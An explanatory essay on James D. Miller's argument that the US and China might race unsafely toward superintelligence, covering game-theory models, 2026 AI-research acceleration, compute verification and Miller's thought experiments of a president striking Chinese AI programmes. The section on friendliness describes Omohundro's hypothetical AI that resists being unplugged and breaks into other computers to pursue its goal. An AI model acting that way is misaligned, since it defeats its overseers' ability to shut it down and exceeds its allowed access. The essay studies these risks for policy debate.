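# James D. Miller on US–China competition and the race to build AI

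## Who Miller is and what he assumed about AI

James D. Miller is an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts who writes about game theory and the dangers of advanced AI. (He is not Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry.) In his book *Singularity Rising*, published in October 2012, James Miller argued that rival nations, such as the United States and China, might rush to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in every field, even if their leaders knew that haste could kill everyone. His argument relies partly on the prisoners' dilemma, a standard piece of game theory, and heavily on his assumptions about how AI would develop. A government has little reason to risk everyone's lives to come first unless first place is worth vastly more than second. Miller thought it would be, because he expected the first AI that could improve itself to far surpass everything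 else on Earth within weeks.

### From game theory to AI

Miller's curriculum vitae lists a law degree from Stanford (1992), a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago (1997) and a post at Smith since 1996. Miller had begun in theoretical physics, according to Danaylov's *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* (2013). He published *Game Theory at Work* in 2003 and a microeconomics textbook in 2008.

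By then he was part of the small group of people who took superintelligence seriously. He spoke at the 2008 Singularity Summit and wrote a guest post for a long online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI would take off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute, works on keeping superintelligent AI safe. It thanked Miller for the post when it published the debate as a book (MIRI 2013), and in July 2013 he was one of its research advisors.

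Miller also wrote about China outside the book, in the articles "A Thousand Chinese Einsteins Every Year" (2007) and "Google's China Ambitions Threaten U.S. National Security" (2018). His later academic papers on AI mostly address technical questions, such as whether an AI might alter its own goals.

Hanson read an advance copy of *Singularity Rising*. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, he wrote that Miller was usually content to be a tutor explaining other people's positions, with a few contributions of his own on the economics. That seems right about the technology, since Miller took the idea of a sudden takeoff largely from Yudkowsky, as he acknowledges.

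### AGI, seed AI and friendliness

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. In a 2012 podcast, as summarised by the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, Miller argued that AGI is possible because brains are essentially organic computers. He reasoned that the steady growth of computing power known as Moore's law is therefore carrying us towards machines smarter than ourselves.

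A seed AI is an AGI of about human ability that can also improve its own code, and so can grow into a superintelligence, which Miller calls an "ultra-AI". This growth is called the intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Eden, Moor and colleagues define it as a runaway series of self-improvement cycles in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last and appears sooner. Their definition is in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection with a chapter by Miller. Miller often calls the explosion "foom", which is Yudkowsky's word. He wrote in his chapter that at the end of the process the AI might be as far above us in intelligence as we are above ants.

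Whether that would be good news depends on the AI's goals. A superintelligence is friendly if its goals are good for humanity, a property most researchers now call alignment. Intelligence does not guarantee friendliness. In another chapter of Eden and colleagues' collection, Steve Omohundro imagines a rational robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Nobody has programmed it to protect itself, but it can't win games if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. More processing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other computers. Both actions would help it win, so it needs no malice to attempt them.

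In his own chapter, Miller supposes that programmers might one day have a "friendly framework", a set of protocols that make it extremely likely that an exploding AI will be well disposed towards humanity. He then argues that a builder might decline to use it. Where he writes about rival nations, however, they are competing for an *obedient* superintelligence, one that does what its owners order. Obedience differs from friendliness, because a machine could obey one government perfectly and be a catastrophe for everybody else. Miller's concern was that a state racing to build an obedient AI would, in its hurry, build one that was neither obedient nor friendly.

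### The explosion, step by step

Miller describes the intelligence explosion as a loop, both in the book and in a 2013 MIRI interview, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*. Somebody creates an AI of about human ability that tries to improve its own mind. The AI searches its source code for a possible improvement, makes a copy of itself with that change, and tests whether the copy is smarter. If it is, the copy replaces the original. The new AI then repeats the process, and because it is smarter, it finds improvements that its predecessor could not.

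Ordinary technical progress gives engineers better tools but leaves their brains as they were, whereas each round of this loop produces a better engineer. The loop's speed also depends on whether improvements get harder to find. Suppose, in a toy calculation (not Miller's), that the first round takes thirty days and every later round takes half as long as the one before, so the rounds last 30 days, then 15, then 7.5. Any number of rounds then fits inside sixty days. If instead each new problem is harder by exactly as much as the AI is smarter, every round takes thirty days. Ten rounds then take most of a year, and the process looks like fast but recognisable industrial progress. If the problems get harder faster than the AI improves, the loop slows down and there is no explosion.

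Miller expected AI to transform itself quickly. The book describes an AI that does so "in a period of weeks, days, or even hours". Hanson found three arguments in the book for such a short period.

Self-reproducing factories built with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, might double in number every hour. At that rate, one factory would become nearly 17 million in a day, so a clever enough AI could get hardware quickly.

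Another argument is that a chimpanzee and John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, are close together on a scale of all possible minds, though we think of them as far apart. An AI that reached a chimpanzee's level might therefore pass through the whole human range quickly, and there would be no particular reason for it to stop at the top.

The last argument is that an AI could reach designs that natural selection could not. Evolution has trouble coordinating several changes at once, so an improvement to the brain that requires many simultaneous changes may never evolve. An AI that redesigns itself can make all of them together, and can use materials and structures that were unavailable to evolution.

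These are decent arguments that there is a lot of room above human intelligence, but weaker arguments about time. Only the factories directly affect speed, and they affect the speed of manufacturing, which helps once the AI has worked out how to build the factories. None of the three addresses how the difficulty of the next improvement compares with the ability of the AI looking for it.

### Hanson's objection and Miller's answer

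Hanson did not see how one human-level AI could overtake the combined power of the rest of the world in weeks. Miller printed the objection in the book, with an illustration Hanson had given him. Some James Bond villains develop superweapons on private islands with a small team of followers. These plots are implausible because weapons development takes time and resources, and a few henchmen, even under an evil genius, won't out-innovate all the world's other weapons developers. A seed AI would likewise have to win an innovation race against all of humanity and, in Miller's phrase, "finish before humanity completes its next stride". A sufficiently smart AI could do that, but according to the same passage, one only a bit brighter than von Neumann would have no chance. This is awkward for the theory because a seed AI starts at about human level and has to become sufficiently smart while everyone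 else is still working.

Hanson also complained that the book imagines a large economy of emulations, which are software copies of human brains, but only a single ultra-AI when it discusses any other kind of AI, and that Miller does not explain the difference. Miller does allow for many competing firms and states before the explosion, but only one machine after it. In a printed reply to Miller's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Hanson called such assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". He later told MIRI that he would instead assume a whole AI industry, in which each firm competes with several others to make a small part of the product, and each innovation adds a little capability. In that world, the country that comes second has AI nearly as good as the winner's. It loses some money and prestige, and perhaps a military edge for a while, but most of the reasons for Miller's desperate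 race are gone.

In the interview with MIRI, Miller agreed that his analysis of AI companies is worthless to anyone who sufficiently discounts an intelligence explosion. He still thought, in large part because of Yudkowsky, that there was a significant chance of one "within a matter of days", and he suspected that an AI made of code that is easy to alter and test could take off once it passed some threshold of intelligence. But he conceded that this would be a sharp break with all past technology, so an outside view, meaning a forecast based on comparable past cases, supports Hanson. His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, was less ready to concede this. People disagree about which cases are comparable, and Yudkowsky had argued that the growth of brains in human evolution points towards an explosion. Muehlhauser preferred to treat each comparison as one model among several and combine them.

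The race argument works even if I. J. Good's idea is uncertain. A leader who puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at one in ten already has reason to fear a rival who reaches it first. But that fear shrinks as the probability falls, and Miller offered no way to determine the probability.

*James Miller*, Khan's summary of a later podcast, reports that Miller still expects an intelligence explosion, with a 90% chance that AI pushes humanity aside and a 10% chance that we become immortal. It predicts human-level AI by about 2030 and nearly godlike AI around 2050. That twenty-year gap is hard to square with an explosion that was supposed to take days, though the dates may partly reflect how Khan summarised the podcast.

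### What the loop looks like in 2026

AI now does a measurable share of the work of improving AI. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers studied Anthropic, a leading American AI company, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change.

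The doubling is an uncertain estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even so, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

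OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, describes something similar. In *Research acceleration* (2026), its report of September 6, it counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, an agent being an AI that carries out tasks by itself. A second report on November 18, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured where the agents succeed. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), gives the figures:

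| Research tasks that would take a person | Done without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rates varied widely around the average, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI wrote in September that people still chose what to research and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

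How much help does it take to double the pace of progress? Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study, worked through this the day after it came out. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reckons that they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also experiments, which need chips. Cotra's simple model weights the two equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

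rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, doubling or tripling the rate of progress takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed to perhaps ten times. When asked informally, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about twelve times. Cotra writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

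So Miller was right that AI would work on AI, which was a risky prediction in 2012. But he imagined a seed AI that edits its own code and tests the copy using almost no resources. The abilities of a modern model lie mostly in billions of numbers set by a training run, and a company has to run experiments on scarce chips to learn whether a change helps. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks are removed. Scarce computing power is why a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, and why each round of improvement has so far taken months and still involved people.

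Hanson's picture has held up better on the number of competitors but rather badly on the division of labour. Several firms in two countries are advancing close together, but the leading ones each train a whole general-purpose model instead of making a small part of another firm's.

A close race can still produce a large lead if AI keeps speeding up AI research. Suppose two companies or two countries are three months apart. When research runs at twice its old speed, that gap equals six months of progress at the old speed. At ten times the old speed, it equals two and a half years, unless the follower can copy or steal what the leader has found. Being second can therefore become frightening even if AI doesn't leap to superintelligence in an afternoon.

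## Why rival nations would take less care

Miller's argument about rival nations is in chapter 5 of *Singularity Rising*. He posted long extracts from the chapter himself, in the comments under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay that the writer Brian Tomasik put on the forum LessWrong in December 2013. Tomasik thought governments would probably end up controlling AI development, or at least working closely with the companies, and he gave a race between the United States and China as one reasonable possibility. Miller's extracts explain why such a race could become reckless. They rest on these premises:

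1. A country that creates an obedient superintelligence gains control of everything, so the technology is worth far more to an army than atomic weapons.
2. The first country to have one can immediately shut down its rivals' projects.
3. Builders who hurry are more likely to create a superintelligence that destroys the world.
4. Leaders on both sides understand all of this.

Miller concludes that the rivals "might go full throttle" anyway. They might also badly want an agreement to slow down but be unable to reach one, because they are in a prisoners' dilemma. Each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither rush. The United States can win by rushing if China holds back, and has to rush to avoid losing if China rushes too. Chinese leaders reason the same way, so both countries rush and face a larger risk than either wanted.

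The argument depends heavily on the second premise. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The four-year lead made little lasting difference because nobody stopped the Soviet scientists from finishing. If the Americans had been able to shut down the Soviet programme the day after their own test, second place would have been worth nothing.

### Who had the idea earlier

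Both the race and the reasoning predate 2012. Tomasik quotes a footnote from a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Chalmers asked whether the military might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because this would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. For the American government, a Chinese superintelligence would be a much greater danger.

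Shulman and Armstrong, two researchers on AI risk, went further in an abstract they posted in 2011. They argued that a state that starts an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals may be many generations of technology ahead before they start their own. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than any single new generation of weapons to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power.

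They also explained why faster development should make AI less safe, which Miller assumes in the extracts. Developers can make an AI progress faster by giving it more computing power, so that it thinks faster or runs as many copies, but then people can no longer supervise it in detail. An AI that makes decisions at that pace needs very general rules, and its behaviour becomes harder to predict. The states that worry least about this are also the most likely to take the lead.

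Shulman and Armstrong found little historical evidence on whether a government would accept such a risk. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, considered whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere. Their calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide what to do about a 10% chance.

### How much care a racer takes

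*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains a mathematical model like the one promised in the 2011 abstract. In this model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking less care.

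In the model, how much care a team gives up depends on its enmity, *e*, which measures how much it minds losing to a rival. A team values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster if its enmity is 1.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower prefers to win whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. So the leader can't afford to be more careful than that:

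winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winning AI has a 30% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity raises that to 60%. The pressure on the leader comes from the team behind it, which fits the result stated in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

The chance of disaster can be worked out for a simple case in which each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

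| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Disaster if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The paper's main findings are that disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity, especially when taking risks counts for more than skill. Information also makes disaster more likely, which surprised the three researchers. Teams without information have to choose a level of safety that suits an average race. When every team knows that the race is close, the leader has to cut its safety almost to nothing, and close races are common.

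The model improves on Miller's argument in a few ways. Care is a matter of degree, so a race can be somewhat dangerous without being suicidal. The value of coming first can also vary, depending on the enmity between the rivals. Tomasik similarly wrote that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing. In the model, a race between two governments also looks safer than one among many developers. Tomasik thought so too, because two governments at least have a chance of negotiating.

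The finding about information seems to weaken the case for inspections, since an inspector who checks how careful a laboratory is will probably also learn how capable it is. But the teams in this model choose their safety once and never bargain, so they can use what they learn only to compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a moderate pace. Secrecy therefore looks helpful when rivals choose once, without seeing each other's choices, but harmful in a long contest where each side can respond to the other. The rivalry between the United States and China is more like the long contest.

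### When the race is a prisoners' dilemma

Miller's premises don't guarantee a prisoners' dilemma, which requires each country to prefer rushing even when it is sure that its rival is being careful. It isn't obvious that a sane government would prefer to rush if doing so might kill everyone.

A country's incentive to rush depends on how much worse disaster would be than losing, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. The risk of disaster is 5% if both countries are careful, 20% if one rushes and 30% if both do. Two countries that behave alike are equally likely to finish first, but a country that rushes alone does so 90% of the time. If disaster is worth 0, the same as losing, the lone rusher's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72. If disaster is worth −200, that payoff falls by 0.2 × 200 = 40, to 32.

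| Expected payoff to | Disaster worth 0 | Disaster worth −200 |
|---|---|---|
| each country, if both are careful | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| a country that rushes alone | 72 | 32 |
| its careful rival | 8 | −32 |
| each country, if both rush | 35 | −25 |

When disaster is worth 0, Miller's game is a prisoners' dilemma. A country does better by rushing whether its rival is careful (72 rather than 47.5) or rushes too (35 rather than 8). So both rush and get 35 each, though each would have got 47.5 if both had been careful.

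When disaster is worth −200, a country that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too (a payoff of 37.5 against 32). If the rival is rushing, it does better by rushing (−25 against −32). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side rushes only if it distrusts the other. With these payoffs, a country should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to be careful.

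The first game changes to the second when disaster is worth about −163. Below −270, a country does best by being careful even if it knows that its rival is rushing, because losing is better than adding its own risk to its rival's. So Miller's conclusion depends on how bad leaders think disaster is compared with losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, making disaster worth −200 instead of 0 lowers enmity from 1 to a third.

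At the other extreme, a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction will accept great danger. If disaster is worth 0 in the example, rushing alone remains the better choice until the chance of disaster reaches 47%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that real officials might likewise tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

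RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published a general version of this calculation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let *A* be the value of coming first and *B* the value of coming second. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates, and if either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*. The game is a prisoners' dilemma if

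(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, which here has the structure of a stag hunt, if the inequality runs the other way. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, since doing so raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*. Because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, there is no level of danger in this model at which a country would stay careful against a rival that rushes. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk, as it does in the example above.

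They also let the race run for many rounds, in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until one of them builds AGI. If faster development earns more in the meantime, countries will hold back only when *c* exceeds the gain from being first by some margin, and that margin is largest while AGI still seems remote. Fear of disaster might then slow a race only when AGI is near, a consequence that deserves more attention than they give it.

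Miller later gave a reason why developers would keep racing even if they feared the result. In *Will artificial superintelligence kill us?*, an essay of May 2023, he supposes that superintelligence is either inherently safe or inherently unsafe. Each developer can then reason that if superintelligence is unsafe, somebody else will cause the disaster anyway, so its own work will at worst bring extinction forward by a few months. It doesn't matter how bad extinction is, because the developer can't prevent it. The argument has some force when there are many developers, but it is weaker for two governments, either of which might stop if the other did. It is also hard to reconcile with the premise in chapter 5 that haste makes disaster more likely.

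### The Manhattan Trap

The best-developed case that the race is a stag hunt comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. These include that superintelligence gives its first owner a military advantage large enough to disarm or overrule all other states, and that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes these things should be afraid to race.

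They argue that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, because other states would keep up if progress were slower. But fast improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones may stop working as the system grows more capable. The same speed that makes a decisive advantage possible therefore makes an accident more likely, and also more destructive, because the machine out of control would be one that can defeat any army.

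Katzke and Futerman add two other dangers. A rival that expects to be disarmed may attack first. Even if the project succeeds, the few people who control the superintelligence will have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

They model the result as a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of holding back too. They therefore think verification, each side's checks on the other, can be far from perfect.

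But the one-in-nine figure comes from payoffs they chose to illustrate the game, and another of their examples supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, they will build it. Few governments would reason like Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

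Katzke and Futerman avoid this result partly because restraint means something different in their game. Restrained countries in *The Manhattan Trap* don't build superintelligence at all, so neither is defeated, whereas careful countries in the example with 47.5 and 72 still compete and one of them will lose. This difference makes restraint much more attractive, but they go too far when they say that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or a coup is enough to make both states prefer it. Suppose winning is worth 100, defeat and disaster are worth 0, and a state that races alone is sure to win unless there is a disaster. A state that values its present position at 90 will hold back once racing carries more than a 10% risk of disaster. One that values it at 50 will race until the risk reaches 50%. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that states want security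 more than dominance, and a government with larger ambitions might still race.

In a trust dilemma, the outcome can depend on what each side believes about the other. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, says one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries is the belief that China would keep going if America slowed down. If he is right, Americans who act on that belief could cause the race they fear.

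### What a lead is for

Advocates of racing often say they want a lead for the sake of safety. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, which a country in a close race could not do. In the same year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

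The formula in *Racing to the precipice* partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a leader with twice the lead can take twice the care and still win. But the teams in that model start with their leads. A country that has to create a lead by hurrying takes less care now in the hope of taking more later, and it has to be willing to stop hurrying once it is ahead.

Katzke and Futerman also object that a rival that can see it is losing has every reason to steal the leader's work or attack. It will hold off only if it still thinks it has a good chance of winning, and a race that close leaves no spare time for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore leaves time for safety only if the United States is far ahead and China either doesn't notice or can't do anything about it.

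Both sides of this dispute assume, at least for argument's sake, that being first is decisive. According to Katzke and Futerman, that would require a sudden advance in military power, like the arrival of nuclear weapons, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. The advance would also have to destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If AI spreads through economies as industrial machinery did, the country that invents it first would not necessarily dominate the others. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely.

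Coming second may even have advantages. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower can benefit from the leader's efforts, and that China may be focusing on using AI widely while the United States focuses on building the most advanced models. But Shulman and Armstrong's point about a few months' lead still holds if AI greatly speeds up its own development, and the speedup METR measured at Anthropic makes their point harder to dismiss than it was in 2011.

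The value of second place affects the race as much as the fear of disaster does. Miller's prisoners' dilemma came from the version of the earlier example in which disaster and losing were both worth 0. If losing is worth 80 instead, being careful is worth 85.5 against a careful rival, while rushing is worth 78.4. Against a rival that rushes, being careful is worth 65.6 and rushing is worth 63. A government would then have no reason to rush, whatever it believes about the other side.

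## Why Miller expected agreements to fail and war to tempt

If two countries that both feared a reckless race agreed to slow down together, Miller doubted that either could check what the other was doing, and he thought a leader who couldn't check might be tempted to attack instead. He made this case in speeches that an imagined American president gives to a group of generals. Three of the speeches, Scenarios 2, 4 and 5, are among the extracts he posted under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. They are thought experiments, and Miller was neither recommending nor predicting the president's actions.

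### The president's three speeches

The main thing that varies between the speeches is how much American spies can find out.

In Scenario 2, the whole Chinese seed AI programme consists of twenty software engineers, so the president has little hope that the CIA will penetrate it. The American programme is small too, and Chinese spies will probably also fail. The president considers proposing that each country monitor the other's programme, but realises that both would cheat by showing inspectors a fake programme while continuing the real one in secret. Since neither side can monitor the other, the president orders the generals to proceed quickly.

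This would be a problem even in a stag hunt, where restraint depends on trusting the rival.

In Scenario 4 the Chinese programme is large enough for American spies to have located it, and it is on track to finish a few months before the American one. The president orders the generals to bomb the Chinese programme immediately. To discourage retaliation, the president plans to tell the Chinese that the American team works aboard submarines their military can't detect, and that if they don't strike back, the United States will treat them extremely well once it has superintelligence.

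In Scenario 5 the spies know that China is about to activate its seed AI, but not where. The president orders a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs, because only killing almost everyone in China has a high chance of stopping the programme. China will reply with biological weapons and hundreds of hydrogen bombs. The president expects fallout and engineered diseases to wipe out the human race eventually, unless an American superintelligence cleans them up. The United States could probably activate a seed AI within a year, but with China gone, the American team would have no reason to hurry and could spend a decade making the AI friendly.

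### The arithmetic of Scenario 5

The president defends the war as a way of making mankind's survival more likely, so it is fair to test it on survival alone. The American team thinks a Chinese AI would have a 20% chance of extinguishing mankind. If the president does nothing, then, mankind survives with a probability of 80%. If the president attacks, assume that everyone eventually dies unless the American AI is both finished and friendly. The president is 90% confident of finishing it within 15 years. Let *f* be the chance that it turns out friendly:

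survival without the strike = 0.8

survival with the strike = 0.9 × *f*

The strike is better only if *f* is greater than 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%. The threshold changes quickly with the danger from the Chinese AI:

| Chance that the Chinese AI ends mankind | Survival without the strike | Chance of friendliness the American AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | more than 100%, which is impossible |
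| 20% | 80% | more than 89% |
| 30% | 70% | more than 78% |
| 50% | 50% | more than 56% |

The president expects to exceed the 89% threshold. With another decade of work, the American AI would have an "extremely high probability" of being friendly, and some of the team hope for a mathematical proof. If that means 98% (Miller gives no figure), the strike raises mankind's chances from 80% to about 88%, so the conclusion follows from the president's numbers.

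But a modest change in the numbers would defeat the argument. If the chance of finishing the American AI after a nuclear war is below 80%, the strike makes survival less likely even if the AI is certain to be friendly. Miller's president can claim 90% because the team works from submarines and secure underground bases. A modern AI project also needs chip factories, power stations and enormous data centres, few of which would still work after hundreds of hydrogen bombs.

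The intelligence could also be wrong. The 20% estimate comes from American developers relying on CIA information about a programme that the CIA can't find. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that China is about to activate anything, and that mankind is safe if it isn't. The strike then removes a 10% risk, and the table shows that a strike can't be worth it at that level.

Counting only survival also gives no weight to the people the war kills. The president admits that over a billion will die, but answers that a friendly AI would let trillions of people live in the future. Eight percent of one trillion is 80 billion, so someone who only adds up lives could accept the trade. But the trade accepts a billion certain deaths in return for a small difference between two guesses. The president also hopes that a superintelligence might use time travel to save the dead, which is hard to read as Miller's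 advice.

In the speech, the president describes calling the Chinese premier before ordering the strike, explaining the danger and asking for a slowdown. The premier denied having an AI programme and probably thought the president was lying to gain time. That suspicion was reasonable, because the president tells the generals that deceiving the Chinese would be acceptable if it helped the American programme win, even if a Chinese superintelligence would be just as safe as an American one. Game theorists call such a warning cheap talk, because a leader who would give it whether or not it was true conveys no information by giving it. In the story the warning is sincere, but the president has no way to prove it, and a billion people die partly as a result.

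### What inspectors could find in 2026

Scenarios 2 and 5 depend on a programme small enough to hide. Some readers of Miller's extracts made the same assumption. One commenter wrote that surveillance would have to detect a few programmers running code in a few rooms. Another agreed that verifying limits on AI would be much harder than verifying nuclear agreements, and mentioned Shulman's suggestion of lie detection, but doubted that governments would tolerate it.

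The most advanced AI now needs far more than a few rooms. The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI. Colossus 2 had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI can also estimate the size of Chinese sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), it put one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

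This weakens the argument of Scenario 2 considerably. If the real programme is twenty people at desks, a fake one needs only twenty more. But a country that wanted to hide a real Colossus 2 behind a fake one would have to pay for both and conceal the real one's electricity supply. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than Miller expected.

They would have more trouble with algorithms, since a discovery might fit in an engineer's notebook. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. In just under four years, a site with the capacity of the one in Inner Mongolia could do what Colossus 2 does today. An agreement that only limited the size of data centres would therefore allow more capable AI each year without anyone breaking it.

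A country could also steal a finished model. The weights, the numbers that training produces, can be copied like any other file, so a thief could skip the training that inspectors were watching for. The thief would still need a lot of chips to run many copies, but it could divert them from other uses.

How a laboratory uses AI internally may be the hardest thing to check. From outside, a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one where thousands of AI agents are developing their successor. An inspector would have to know what the chips are doing, and developers have strong reasons to keep that secret. Anthropic kept some of METR's evidence from its competitors, and a government would presumably be even less willing to show such evidence to a foreign rival.

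Verification is now possible for the part of AI development that uses the most electricity, but it is still difficult for the parts that matter most in a sudden takeoff. If a seed AI could improve itself with very little computing power, as Miller imagined, the conditions of Scenario 2 would return.

### Sabotage as a threat

If inspectors can find a data centre, an attacker can bomb it. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Delaney summarises the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, so they will use force to prevent it,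 starting with cyberattacks on its data centres and perhaps going as far as physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. A government that expects such attacks has less reason to try to build superintelligence alone.

Scenario 4 has the same targets, but the president there attacks without warning in order to win. Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat and can avoid the attack by stopping. Miller considers such a threat in Scenario 5, where the president decides against it because the Chinese would move their developers out of reach. The best reason to think that deterrence could work today, though it fails in Miller's story, is that a data centre drawing 946 megawatts can't be moved in an afternoon as twenty engineers can.

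A threatened government could still bury or scatter its next data centres, which would also make them harder to inspect. And a government that threatens to attack a rival for getting too close to superintelligence needs some way to tell how close the rival is. The president's spies can report the moment a seed AI is activated, but real progress may have no such moment. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable. A government that is unsure where its rival stands could easily attack too early or wait too long.

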